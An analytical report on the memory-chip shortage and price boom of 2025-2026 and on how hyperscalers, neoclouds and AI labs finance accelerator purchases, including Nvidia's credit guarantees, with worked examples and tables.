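Memory makers have gone further through the boom-bust cycle than any other suppliers of AI hardware. They cut output and investment in 2023, ran short of DRAM in 2025, and by autumn 2026 were charging several times the old price and building new factories. In November, the research firm TrendForce forecast that prices of NAND storage memory would start falling in early 2027. DRAM is still scarce, and SK hynix says it has effectively sold all it can make until 2029.

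### Why there was too little DRAM

Memory plants take a long time to build, so in 2025 and 2026 the industry lacked the plants it had not started during the 2023 slump. Makers had little reason to catch up sooner. In late 2024 they were still cutting output of DDR3 and DDR4, older types of ordinary DRAM, because demand was weak and stocks were high, according to I-Connect007's *Downstream Inventory Reduction Eases DRAM Price Decline in 2Q25*. Global DRAM revenue fell 5.5% in the first quarter of 2025, to $27.0 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

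Forecasters did not see the shortage coming either. In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that prices would peak late that year and fall from early 2026. I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* reported that memory makers planned to spend their 2026 budgets mainly on upgrading existing lines. By March 2026 they were short of cleanroom space (the dust-free halls that house the machines), according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026).

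The shift to HBM worsened the shortage of ordinary DRAM. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, for the same number of bits. If a maker moves 20 of its 100 wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls 20% and its total output of bits falls 13%. In mid-2025, HBM3e, then the main type of HBM, cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025), so a wafer of HBM brought in about a third more money than a wafer of DDR5.

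AI then also raised demand for ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other software, need many ordinary processors alongside GPUs. Cloud companies used to install one ordinary processor for every four GPUs and now install one for every two, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each ordinary processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems also has nearly three times as much DRAM as in the previous generation.

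By late 2026 ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 in September, or $3 per gigabit, while HBM4, the newest type of HBM, was heading towards $4 per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If HBM4 needs three times as many wafers per gigabit as DDR5, which is Micron's ratio for an earlier generation of HBM, a wafer of HBM4 would earn less than half as much as a wafer of DDR5. It would still earn less at $5.50 per gigabit, the top of TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). This rough comparison suggests that accelerator designers will have to pay more for HBM or rely on contracts to keep makers from moving wafers back to DDR5.

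Some customers are stretching their HBM supply by using stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. Nvidia is reportedly one of them (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The same 24 layers then make three stacks instead of two, which allows more accelerators, but each has a third less memory unless the layers themselves hold more. SK hynix says denser layers in the next generation will make up much of the difference.

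### A boom in prices

World DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Many reports set this beside a 4% rise in shipments, which 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) shows is growth since the previous quarter. Higher prices would explain most of the revenue growth even if shipments had grown 25% over the year, because the average price would still have nearly quadrupled.

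Over a full year, NAND revenue rose about 400% while makers shipped only 14% more bits, according to Choi (2026) in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. The price per bit therefore rose to about 4.4 times its level a year earlier.

The table combines figures from TrendForce and Counterpoint, whose estimates differ slightly. TrendForce's latest figures come from 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published growth rates.

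| Quarter | World DRAM revenue ($bn) |
| --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 27 |
| Q3 2025 | about 42 |
| Q1 2026 | 97 |
| Q2 2026 | about 155 |
| Q3 2026 | 193 |

In this boom, buyers are paying several times as much for only a little more memory, so revenue could fall a long way without anyone using less of it. If the boom were in volume, makers would already have built the factories and found users for the extra chips.

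Modest changes in supply and demand might be enough to move memory prices sharply. In the invented DRAM market used earlier, each 5% price cut leads buyers to take 1% more. The price quadruples if buyers would want about 31% more memory at the old price than makers can supply. If supply then grows 25% in a year and underlying demand grows 10%, the price roughly halves. Real buyers may respond more strongly, especially PC and phone makers, whose shipments have fallen about 20%. Cheaper memory would restore some of those shipments.

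High prices also make new factories look very profitable. Suppose a factory costs $400 to build for each chip it can make in a year, and each chip costs $30 in materials and power. The owner recovers the investment in five years if chips sell for $110, and in less than one year if they sell for $440. But chips from a factory ordered today will sell at 2028 or 2029 prices, and the owner will keep running the factory even if the price has fallen back to $110.

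The makers can survive a steep fall in prices. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. If its costs and volumes stayed the same, its prices could fall by about 80% before it made a loss. A repeat of the 61% fall in DRAM prices between 2018 and 2019 would leave it with a margin of nearly 50%. The three large makers therefore look unlikely to go bankrupt as Qimonda and Elpida did, but they will also feel less pressure to stop expanding when prices begin to fall.

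Buyers' budgets may limit prices first. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that large cloud companies' capital spending would rise 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. If total spending in 2026 is 100, spending on memory would rise from 47 to 102, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall 9%, from 53 to 48. Yet Nvidia expects to sell 75% more. Accelerators contain memory, which explains part of the conflict, but the two forecasts are unlikely to both be right unless budgets grow much faster. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue.

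### New factories, mostly for 2028

SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company expects to spend much more in 2027, partly to raise output at its first factory in Yongin. It is also building another factory in Cheongju, M17.

In late 2025, Samsung planned to open its fifth factory at Pyeongtaek in 2028, and Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and supply from New York starting in 2030. Both companies have had good reason to hurry since then, but Counterpoint still said in November 2026 that the main new DRAM factories would not start producing until 2028.

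Makers can also raise output without new buildings by shrinking their circuits. TrendForce expects new buildings and smaller circuits to increase the supply of DRAM bits strongly from 2026 to 2028, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!.

China's CXMT is the main newcomer to an industry that Jeho Lee had thought closed to new entrants. Its share of world DRAM revenue slipped from 10% in the second quarter of 2026 to 9% in the third, and Counterpoint expects more pressure as rivals ship expensive HBM4. CXMT's output may still be growing quickly, because its revenue share falls when rivals sell more expensive products. In December 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that CXMT would add capacity more slowly until its new plants were finished, but would still outgrow the industry by a wide margin through better processes.

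CXMT is also betting on a more compact memory cell, 4F², according to headlines on 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). The usual 6F² cell is 50% larger, so the new design could in principle fit 50% more cells on the same silicon. Micron studied it for 20 years and sees no practical benefit. SK hynix is also developing it, while getting as much as it can from the old layout. If the design works, DRAM output could grow faster than the number of new factories suggests.

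Chinese supply matters more in NAND. YMTC made 14% of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25% and SK hynix with 22%, according to Counterpoint figures in 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. TrendForce expects world NAND output to grow 25–30% in 2027 and new equipment to raise Chinese makers' share to nearly 19%, according to its price-tracking service, DRAMeXchange. If their 2026 share is about 14%, Chinese makers would have to raise output by roughly 70% and would supply over a third of the industry's growth.

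The older NAND makers are also expanding again after cutting investment, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026). SK hynix expects NAND demand to grow slightly less than 20% in 2027. If supply grows 25–30%, the surplus would be about 6–10%, which would lower prices by 25–40% in the hypothetical market above.

### What the long-term agreements fix

SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies. The agreements usually run for five years and cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes both SK hynix and Samsung as sold out until 2029. SK hynix bases its own claim on signed contracts and on demand still under negotiation, which it says reflects customers' specific purchasing plans and will very probably lead to sales. It plans to keep contracts at about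 half of capacity and use the rest to respond to the market, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*.

The contracts fix volume more firmly than price. SK hynix says prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and that deposits help ensure customers place their orders, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. In July the company had mentioned deposits or similar safeguards in only some of its contracts, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. SK hynix has not said how large the deposits are or what it costs a customer to leave, and those terms will largely determine how well the contracts hold.

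Suppose a customer agrees to buy 100 units a year from SK hynix for five years at the market price, but never below $60 or above $120 a unit. The market price starts at $100, and the customer pays a deposit of $5,000, a tenth of the expected total. If the price falls to $60, the customer pays $60 and has no reason to complain. SK hynix's revenue from the contract falls by 40%, even though both sides have kept to it.

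If the price falls to $40 after one year, the customer overpays by $20 on each of the remaining 400 units, or $8,000 in total. It would save $3,000 by giving up the deposit and buying elsewhere, unless the contract has other penalties. With only two years left, it would overpay by $4,000, which is less than the deposit, so it should stay. A deposit therefore gives customers the least reason to stay early in a long contract, and most of SK hynix's contracts are new. After the 2021 shortage, some foundry customers in this position paid to leave, and others negotiated lower prices or smaller volumes.

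Contracts also concentrate any change in demand on uncontracted memory. If half of all DRAM is under contract and total demand falls 10%, demand for the other half falls 20%. The same happens in reverse during a shortage. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in September that the spread of long-term agreements was likely to worsen the imbalance in 2027.

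*SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the memory industry's boom-and-bust pattern as giving way, for now, to something closer to a contracted business. The contracts give makers a better view of demand than they had in 2018, when server contracts usually fixed prices for only a quarter. But buyers signed them during a severe shortage, when they gave up little by promising to buy.

As further evidence of demand, SK hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. These requests may include a good deal of double ordering. Rising prices show that the present shortage is real, but the factor of two is not a reliable measure of its size.

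### The first signs of a turn

Memory makers' shares fell in October 2026, before memory prices fell, partly on fears that the new factories would cause a glut by 2029. SK hynix cited the fall in chip shares when it stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its American storage business. SK hynix's own shares rose 11% on 28 October, the day it reported its results and described its contracts.

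NAND buyers then began to hold back. On 5 November, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers thought prices could rise no further after about 18 months of gains. Chinese cloud companies also sharply cut their planned orders for solid-state drives, which store data on NAND chips. They had trouble getting GPUs, already held large stocks of memory, and were taking longer than expected to earn money from AI. US cloud companies ordered more, but not enough to offset the cuts, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026).

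US export rules on accelerators can reduce demand for memory even where the memory remains legal to sell, because a company that cannot get GPUs does not need the drives it would have used with them.

These are TrendForce's forecasts of quarterly changes in contract prices. The second-quarter figures come from TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, and the third-quarter figures from DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The rest come from TrendForce's November forecasts.

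| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | NAND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2026 | up to +63% | up to +75% |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to +18% | +10% to +15% |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to +15% | +8% to +13% |
| Q1 2027 | +5% to +10% | −5% to 0% |
| Q2 2027 | +3% to +8% | falling |
| Q3 2027 | 0% to +5% | – |
| Q4 2027 | 0% to +5% | – |
| Q1 2028 | falling | – |

As recently as early October, TrendForce expected NAND prices to rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). In July it expected the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2027. But spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, are already falling. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reported a steep drop in November, and the average price of a common NAND wafer fell another 3% in the 23 November update.

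The evidence for a turn in DRAM is much weaker. Chinese cloud companies also cut orders for server DRAM that were not under contract, but US companies quickly took the supply they gave up. Spot prices slipped by less than 1% in late November. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip still cost about $60 on the spot market, a quarter more than the contract price in September, which suggests that buyers in a hurry were still short of chips.

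TrendForce nevertheless expects DRAM prices to fall across all products from the first quarter of 2028 if server shipments grow more slowly and supply keeps rising. In its pessimistic case, server makers run down their stocks, neoclouds invest less, and prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. TrendForce says companies in the supply chain are already reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worry that the US midterm results could slow data-centre building, that Nvidia could change how it helps neoclouds pay, and that export rules could tighten.

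TrendForce's predictions of when prices will change deserve little confidence. It predicted that DRAM prices would fall in early 2026, just before the largest rise in the industry's history. PC Gamer reported that TrendForce called the spring 2026 dip in retail prices a short-term adjustment, which proved correct. In early November it expected DRAM price rises to speed up in the first quarter of 2027, but by the end of the month it was forecasting when they would end. Its view of NAND is more believable because it rests on orders that buyers have already cut.

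Even the lowered forecasts show revenue growing in 2027, by 69% to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and by 29% to $419 billion for NAND. This growth does not rule out a downturn, because prices rose so much during 2026. TrendForce's figures imply DRAM revenue of about $680 billion in 2026, with roughly $236 billion of it in the last quarter. If every quarter of 2027 matched that one, annual revenue would still grow 39%. Annual revenue could therefore still be growing well after prices had started to fall.

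### The memory makers' reply

Samsung expects the memory shortage to last through 2028, and SK hynix expects it to last until 2030. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, but it is cautious about 2028 and has sharply cut its price targets for both companies' shares.

Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy at Samsung's chip division, told a conference in November that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market, so their financial troubles are unlikely to threaten the growth of AI. His reasoning is fair while other buyers are waiting for memory, but in a balanced market, losing 8% of demand would matter a great deal. In the hypothetical market above, the price would have to fall by about a third to clear the resulting surplus.

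SK hynix argues that building more factories will not raise supply proportionally, because HBM takes more resources to produce and each new generation of smaller circuits adds fewer extra bits than the last. This is probably true for now, but it would become less true if demand for HBM weakened, because makers could use the same wafers to produce about three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM. A fall in accelerator orders would push more ordinary DRAM onto the market just as cloud companies were buying less of everything.

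SK hynix also plans to put up the shells of its new factories early, then open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. This should save a good deal of money if demand disappoints. But it also removes the shortage of cleanroom space that has limited output in 2026, so SK hynix and any rival that does the same could add capacity much faster than before.

Whether SK hynix holds back on expansion will depend partly on its competitors. Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake it in HBM in 2027, and CXMT and YMTC are expanding from a smaller base. At margins of 80%, a new machine would still pay for itself if prices halved, and a maker that left its cleanroom empty would lose sales to competitors. Memory makers kept adding output as prices fell in 2007, when they were earning far less.

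## How the buyers pay, and what could make them stop

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta used to pay for their data centres almost entirely from their own profits. By autumn 2026 three of the four were spending more cash than they took in. A growing share of Nvidia's accelerators was also going to customers who depend on money from investors, lenders or Nvidia itself.

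### Spending that outruns cash

The four companies' capital spending passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft's quarterly figure in the table comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent in Q3 2026 |
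| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210.2 |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending. Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion for the year but cut that by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity.

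None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be 35 to 39% more than in 2026.

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Raising the four companies' capital spending to $1 trillion would take about $270 billion more than in 2026, over four times the $62 billion they had left. They would have to borrow most of that or earn it from growth in their existing businesses.

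The buyers' cloud businesses are growing fast. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Amazon believes AWS can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company can fund its plan.

Alphabet also had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four and a half times its planned capital spending for 2026, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments run for several years and include inventory and energy as well as equipment. They should make Alphabet's orders harder to cut than the forecasts Cisco's suppliers relied on in 2000, but they would also increase Alphabet's losses if it did not need the capacity.

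### Customers outside the big cloud companies

Nvidia's data-centre sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in the October quarter, up about 71% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else, mainly neoclouds, AI companies, governments and ordinary businesses, grew 195% to $47.5 billion over the same period.

Nvidia forecasts 75% growth in fiscal 2028. If hyperscalers raise their purchases from Nvidia by 37%, in line with a $1 trillion budget, sales to its other customers would have to grow by about 120% to meet that forecast. The gap between the two growth rates is probably smaller, because hyperscalers may spend a larger share of their budgets on Nvidia's equipment and they also rent machines from neoclouds. But the forecast still seems to depend on very fast growth in sales to the customers with the least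 cash of their own.

Much of their money comes from investors. Venture capital funding for AI passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business*). Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said AI companies spend about 70% of such funding on computing power. That would be $280 billion, more than Nvidia's revenue of $178 billion in the six months to July. But the companies will spend the money over more than six months, and part of it will pay for renting machines already in service. Kress also said that nearly 20 AI start-ups were selling at a rate of over $1 billion a year, up from 13 around the end of 2025.

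Kress expects AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). On revenue of $741 billion, that would be about $185 billion of equipment. The labs can spread the cost by renting the equipment from cloud companies. Over six years, which is how long Alphabet assumes its servers last, $185 billion of equipment costs about $31 billion a year, before interest, electricity and the cloud company's profit. A second year of equal purchases raises the yearly bill to $62 billion, and a third to $93 billion. The labs' revenue therefore has to keep growing for several years even if their purchases stay flat.

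### When rents justify another order

Some Hopper contracts renewed at double the rent, which is strong evidence that computing power was scarce in late 2026. The higher rents also help owners borrow, because a machine that brings in rent for longer can support a larger loan.

Suppose an accelerator and its share of the building cost $50,000, electricity and upkeep cost $5,000 a year, and customers rent the accelerator 90% of the time.

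| Rent per hour | Yearly income after running costs | Years to recover the $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 | $34,400 | 1.5 |
| $2.50 | $14,700 | 3.4 |
| $1.25 | $4,900 | 10.3 |
| $0.60 | −$300 | never |

An owner who expects the machine to last six years needs about $1.70 an hour to recover its cost, before interest, but only about $0.63 to keep it running. If rents fell from $2.50 to $1.25, owners would keep every machine in service, but nobody would have a good reason to buy another. Orders can therefore collapse while existing machines remain fully used, so rents would be an earlier warning sign than utilisation.

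### Bonds, private credit and leases

By mid-2026, AI companies accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which are bonds issued by safer borrowers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). AI companies also use private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that private credit to AI-related companies, a category that also includes big-data and cloud companies, had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. The study estimates it could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

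Private lenders charge these companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, about the same as the 6.1 they charge other borrowers. Aldasoro and his co-authors conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders expect too much profit. This does not quite follow, because a company can have an average chance of default and a small chance of enormous profits, which only its shareholders would receive. The length of the loans may matter more. They last 4.7 years on average, so many borrowers will need to repay or refinance around 2030.

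Cloud companies can also lease data centres that others build. Meta is putting up about $8 billion, or 20%, of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and outside investors must provide the rest. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that long leases of this kind often contain exit clauses. If a tenant uses one, the building's owner and lenders bear much of the loss. The BIS also warns that the parties disclose little about these deals and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders.

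### Loans backed by chips

A neocloud often borrows against its accelerators. Suppose one buys $100 million of them with $20 million of its own money and a five-year loan of $80 million at 10% interest. In the first year it owes $16 million of principal and $8 million of interest, and it spends $6 million on running costs. If it collects $40 million in rent, it has $10 million left. If rents fall 40%, it collects $24 million and is $6 million short.

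If the neocloud repays the $16 million and then defaults at the end of that year, it still owes the lender $64 million. If newer chips have reduced the old ones' value to $50 million, the lender loses $14 million. The lender will probably keep the machines running under a new owner, because rents still exceed running costs, but it will be reluctant to finance the next neocloud's order.

Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that chips make awkward collateral because Nvidia controls how quickly new models replace them. Nvidia reassures the bank by promising to pay for a minimum part of a neocloud's capacity. It also takes a share of any rent above that level. If Nvidia guaranteed $30 million of rent in the example, it would pay nothing before the fall in rent and take part of the $10 million surplus. After the fall, it would pay the missing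 $6 million.

This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. Nvidia has also announced nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI labs and agreed to pay cloud companies $29 billion for services, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) counts $101 billion of Nvidia shareholdings in AI start-ups and neoclouds. If those companies spent an equal sum on Nvidia's products in one year, that would make up almost a quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue. The real share is probably much lower, because Nvidia built up the holdings over several years and the companies have other expenses.

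Kress told investors that Nvidia is not making loans and that independent lenders judge every deal on its merits. This differs from Lucent, which lent telecom carriers the money to buy its equipment. But lenders will judge a deal more favourably when Nvidia has promised to cover part of any loss.

### Who pays if OpenAI cannot

In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed guarantees that could cost it up to $108.5 billion. About $3.5 billion backs leases for AI cloud companies, and $105 billion supports a single campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the data centre there and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nvidia. Nvidia will be the site's only supplier of AI computing equipment. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to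 provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

The contract is a residual value guarantee, a promise that the site will still be worth a certain amount if the tenant leaves. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to a car lease. The guaranteed value includes the cost of the data centre, its power supply and the transmission lines, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. It does not include the accelerators.

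Suppose one part of the campus has a guaranteed value of $20 billion and OpenAI stops paying. SB Energy looks for a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia covers the shortfall. OpenAI must then repay Nvidia.

| What the site is worth without OpenAI | Nvidia pays | OpenAI owes Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion or more | nothing | nothing |
| $14 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| $5 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |

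A company that cannot pay its rent is unlikely to repay $15 billion, so Nvidia should expect to recover little. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the promise somewhat more broadly than The Next Web does, as covering defined parts of the lease and power payments as well as the residual value. The difference could matter because those payments would still be due while SB Energy looked for a tenant.

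The guarantee takes effect in stages as data centres open between 2028 and 2030, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia would apparently owe very little under the guarantee, though it would lose the sales it expected. Nvidia expects $150–200 billion of sales at the site. At a gross margin of 72%, those sales would produce a gross profit of $108–144 billion, about enough to cover the maximum loss. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone, so it could probably pay a large claim.

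The more serious problem is that the guarantee would cost Nvidia the most when it could least afford it. Another tenant would quickly take the site if OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes while computing power was scarce. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen short across the industry, the buildings would be hard to let and Nvidia's own sales would be falling.

Investors reacted badly in July to reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion. Its shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026). The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt rose from $40,000 to $82,000, which is still low. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site, according to The State of AI. At the same rate per gigawatt as the first 4.25, that would add about $94 billion.

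### A race for a few dominant positions

Companies may be spending this much partly because they fear losing to each other. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, models the boom as a contest in which a few firms will take most of the revenue. In the model, each firm counts all the revenue it would win by investing more and ignores that some of it would come from rivals, so together the firms invest too much.

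A simple textbook contest shows how this works. Suppose that if the industry invests a total of *X* billion dollars, it earns revenue of 40√*X* billion. Each of four firms invests *x* and receives a share of revenue equal to its share of investment, so its profit is

$$\frac{x}{X} \times 40\sqrt{X} - x.$$

A single owner would invest $400 billion, because each additional dollar would bring in less than a dollar, while four competing firms would invest about $306 billion each.

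| | Best total for the industry | Four firms racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment ($bn) | 400 | 1,225 |
| Revenue ($bn) | 800 | 1,400 |
| Profit ($bn) | 400 | 175 |
| Profit if revenue is 20% lower ($bn) | 240 | −105 |

In the race, the last $1 billion a firm invests brings it $1 billion of revenue. Only $0.57 billion of that is new to the industry, and the other $0.43 billion comes from its three rivals.

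The working paper's own model adds debt, shareholdings between firms and an advantage for those that invest early. It also assumes that AI hardware has few other uses, so firms that have to sell it in a bust get very low prices. With figures from company accounts and published deals, the model puts investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level in a baseline that the paper describes as conservative. This rises to about three times when customers respond less to lower prices. Extra capacity then creates little new revenue, and more of what a firm gains comes from its rivals.

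The result is hard to use as a forecast because the range is wide and nobody knows how much more computing power people would buy if it became much cheaper. The assumption that a few firms will take most of the revenue may also be wrong. If several labs can sell similar models profitably, a firm loses less by falling slightly behind and has less reason to race.

Firms can invest above the efficient level and still sell all their capacity. In the example, the four firms invest three times the efficient amount, sell everything and make a profit. The BIS result therefore does not imply that a third of AI computing power will stand idle, but it does mean that the industry can absorb a smaller shortfall in revenue. If revenue falls 20% short, the racing firms lose money, while a single owner would still be comfortably profitable.

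Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, interpret the same spending much more favourably. They treat it as a sign of how much firms expect AI to raise productivity, and calculate that it implies an extra 5 to 58 percentage points of total economic growth by 2030. If part of the spending comes from rivalry, as the BIS paper argues, estimates based on investment alone would be too high.

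### What could cut orders suddenly

Disappointing revenue, even outside AI, is the most obvious reason the buyers might cut spending. Alphabet's search business pays for many of its data centres. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, when analysts had expected 15%, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the next day even though cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's advertising growth also fell short of expectations. A hyperscaler whose older business weakens might have to cut its AI budget while its AI customers are still asking for more capacity.

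More expensive credit would hurt neoclouds and AI labs first. In the chip-loan example, raising the interest rate from 10% to 12% adds $1.6 million to the first year's costs, far less than the $16 million lost when rents fall 40%. If a lender refused to make the next loan, the damage would be greater, because the neocloud couldn't order any more chips. The BIS thinks either higher interest rates or disappointment with AI could make lenders pull back. The 2026 conflict in Iran has made higher rates more likely by pushing up oil prices and inflation.

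Late data centres mostly postpone orders. Microsoft's $5 billion cut was one example, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But if many buildings are late at once, customers may accumulate chips they cannot install and then stop ordering for several quarters. Suppliers would struggle to tell that pause from a real fall in demand.

The failure of one large customer could be serious because several companies depend on the same few buyers. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI's plans would involve roughly $600 billion of Nvidia equipment through 2030 if the Ohio arrangement is extended. Spread evenly from August 2026, that is about $136 billion a year, or 18% of Nvidia's forecast revenue for fiscal 2028. While accelerators are scarce, others would probably buy most of what OpenAI gave up, as they did when the H20 lost its market in 2025. But the BIS working paper finds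 that one firm's failure can spread through loans and shareholdings, especially in a more concentrated industry, so the surviving customers might be short of money too.

New export rules on China would have little effect on Nvidia's near-term forecast, which already assumes no revenue from data-centre accelerators there. Rules that covered more countries would hurt Nvidia more, because government AI projects outside the United States are among the fast-growing customers it is counting on.

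A slowdown in AI development, whether companies agreed to it or governments imposed it, could affect chip demand quite differently depending on its form. If a lab uses half its computing power to train new models and a new limit halves that training, its demand falls by a quarter, unless it uses the spare machines to serve customers, which it probably would during a shortage. A limit on new data centres or chip purchases would reduce orders directly. Fitzgerald predicts $1 trillion of spending in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing" of AI.

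### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Alphabet had the worst day in its history on 29 October, losing $500 billion of its market value. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results that evening, though Microsoft's had risen about 4%. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St.

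Accelerator orders do not seem to have changed. Twelve days after the Nasdaq's fall, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 and reported larger supply commitments. The forecast is the better evidence, because the quarter ended in October and Nvidia probably made most of the new commitments before the worst of the sell-off. The four big cloud companies had published their spending plans about a week before the fall, so those plans don't reflect any response to it.

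Chinese cloud companies did cut some of their orders from memory makers that autumn, but for other reasons, and the cuts began before the steepest falls in share prices.

Lower share prices could still reduce orders later. An AI lab or neocloud that planned to sell new shares would raise less money, and lenders often become cautious at the same time. Hyperscalers are better protected because they can fund orders from profits and bond sales.

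### Are sales limited by computing power?

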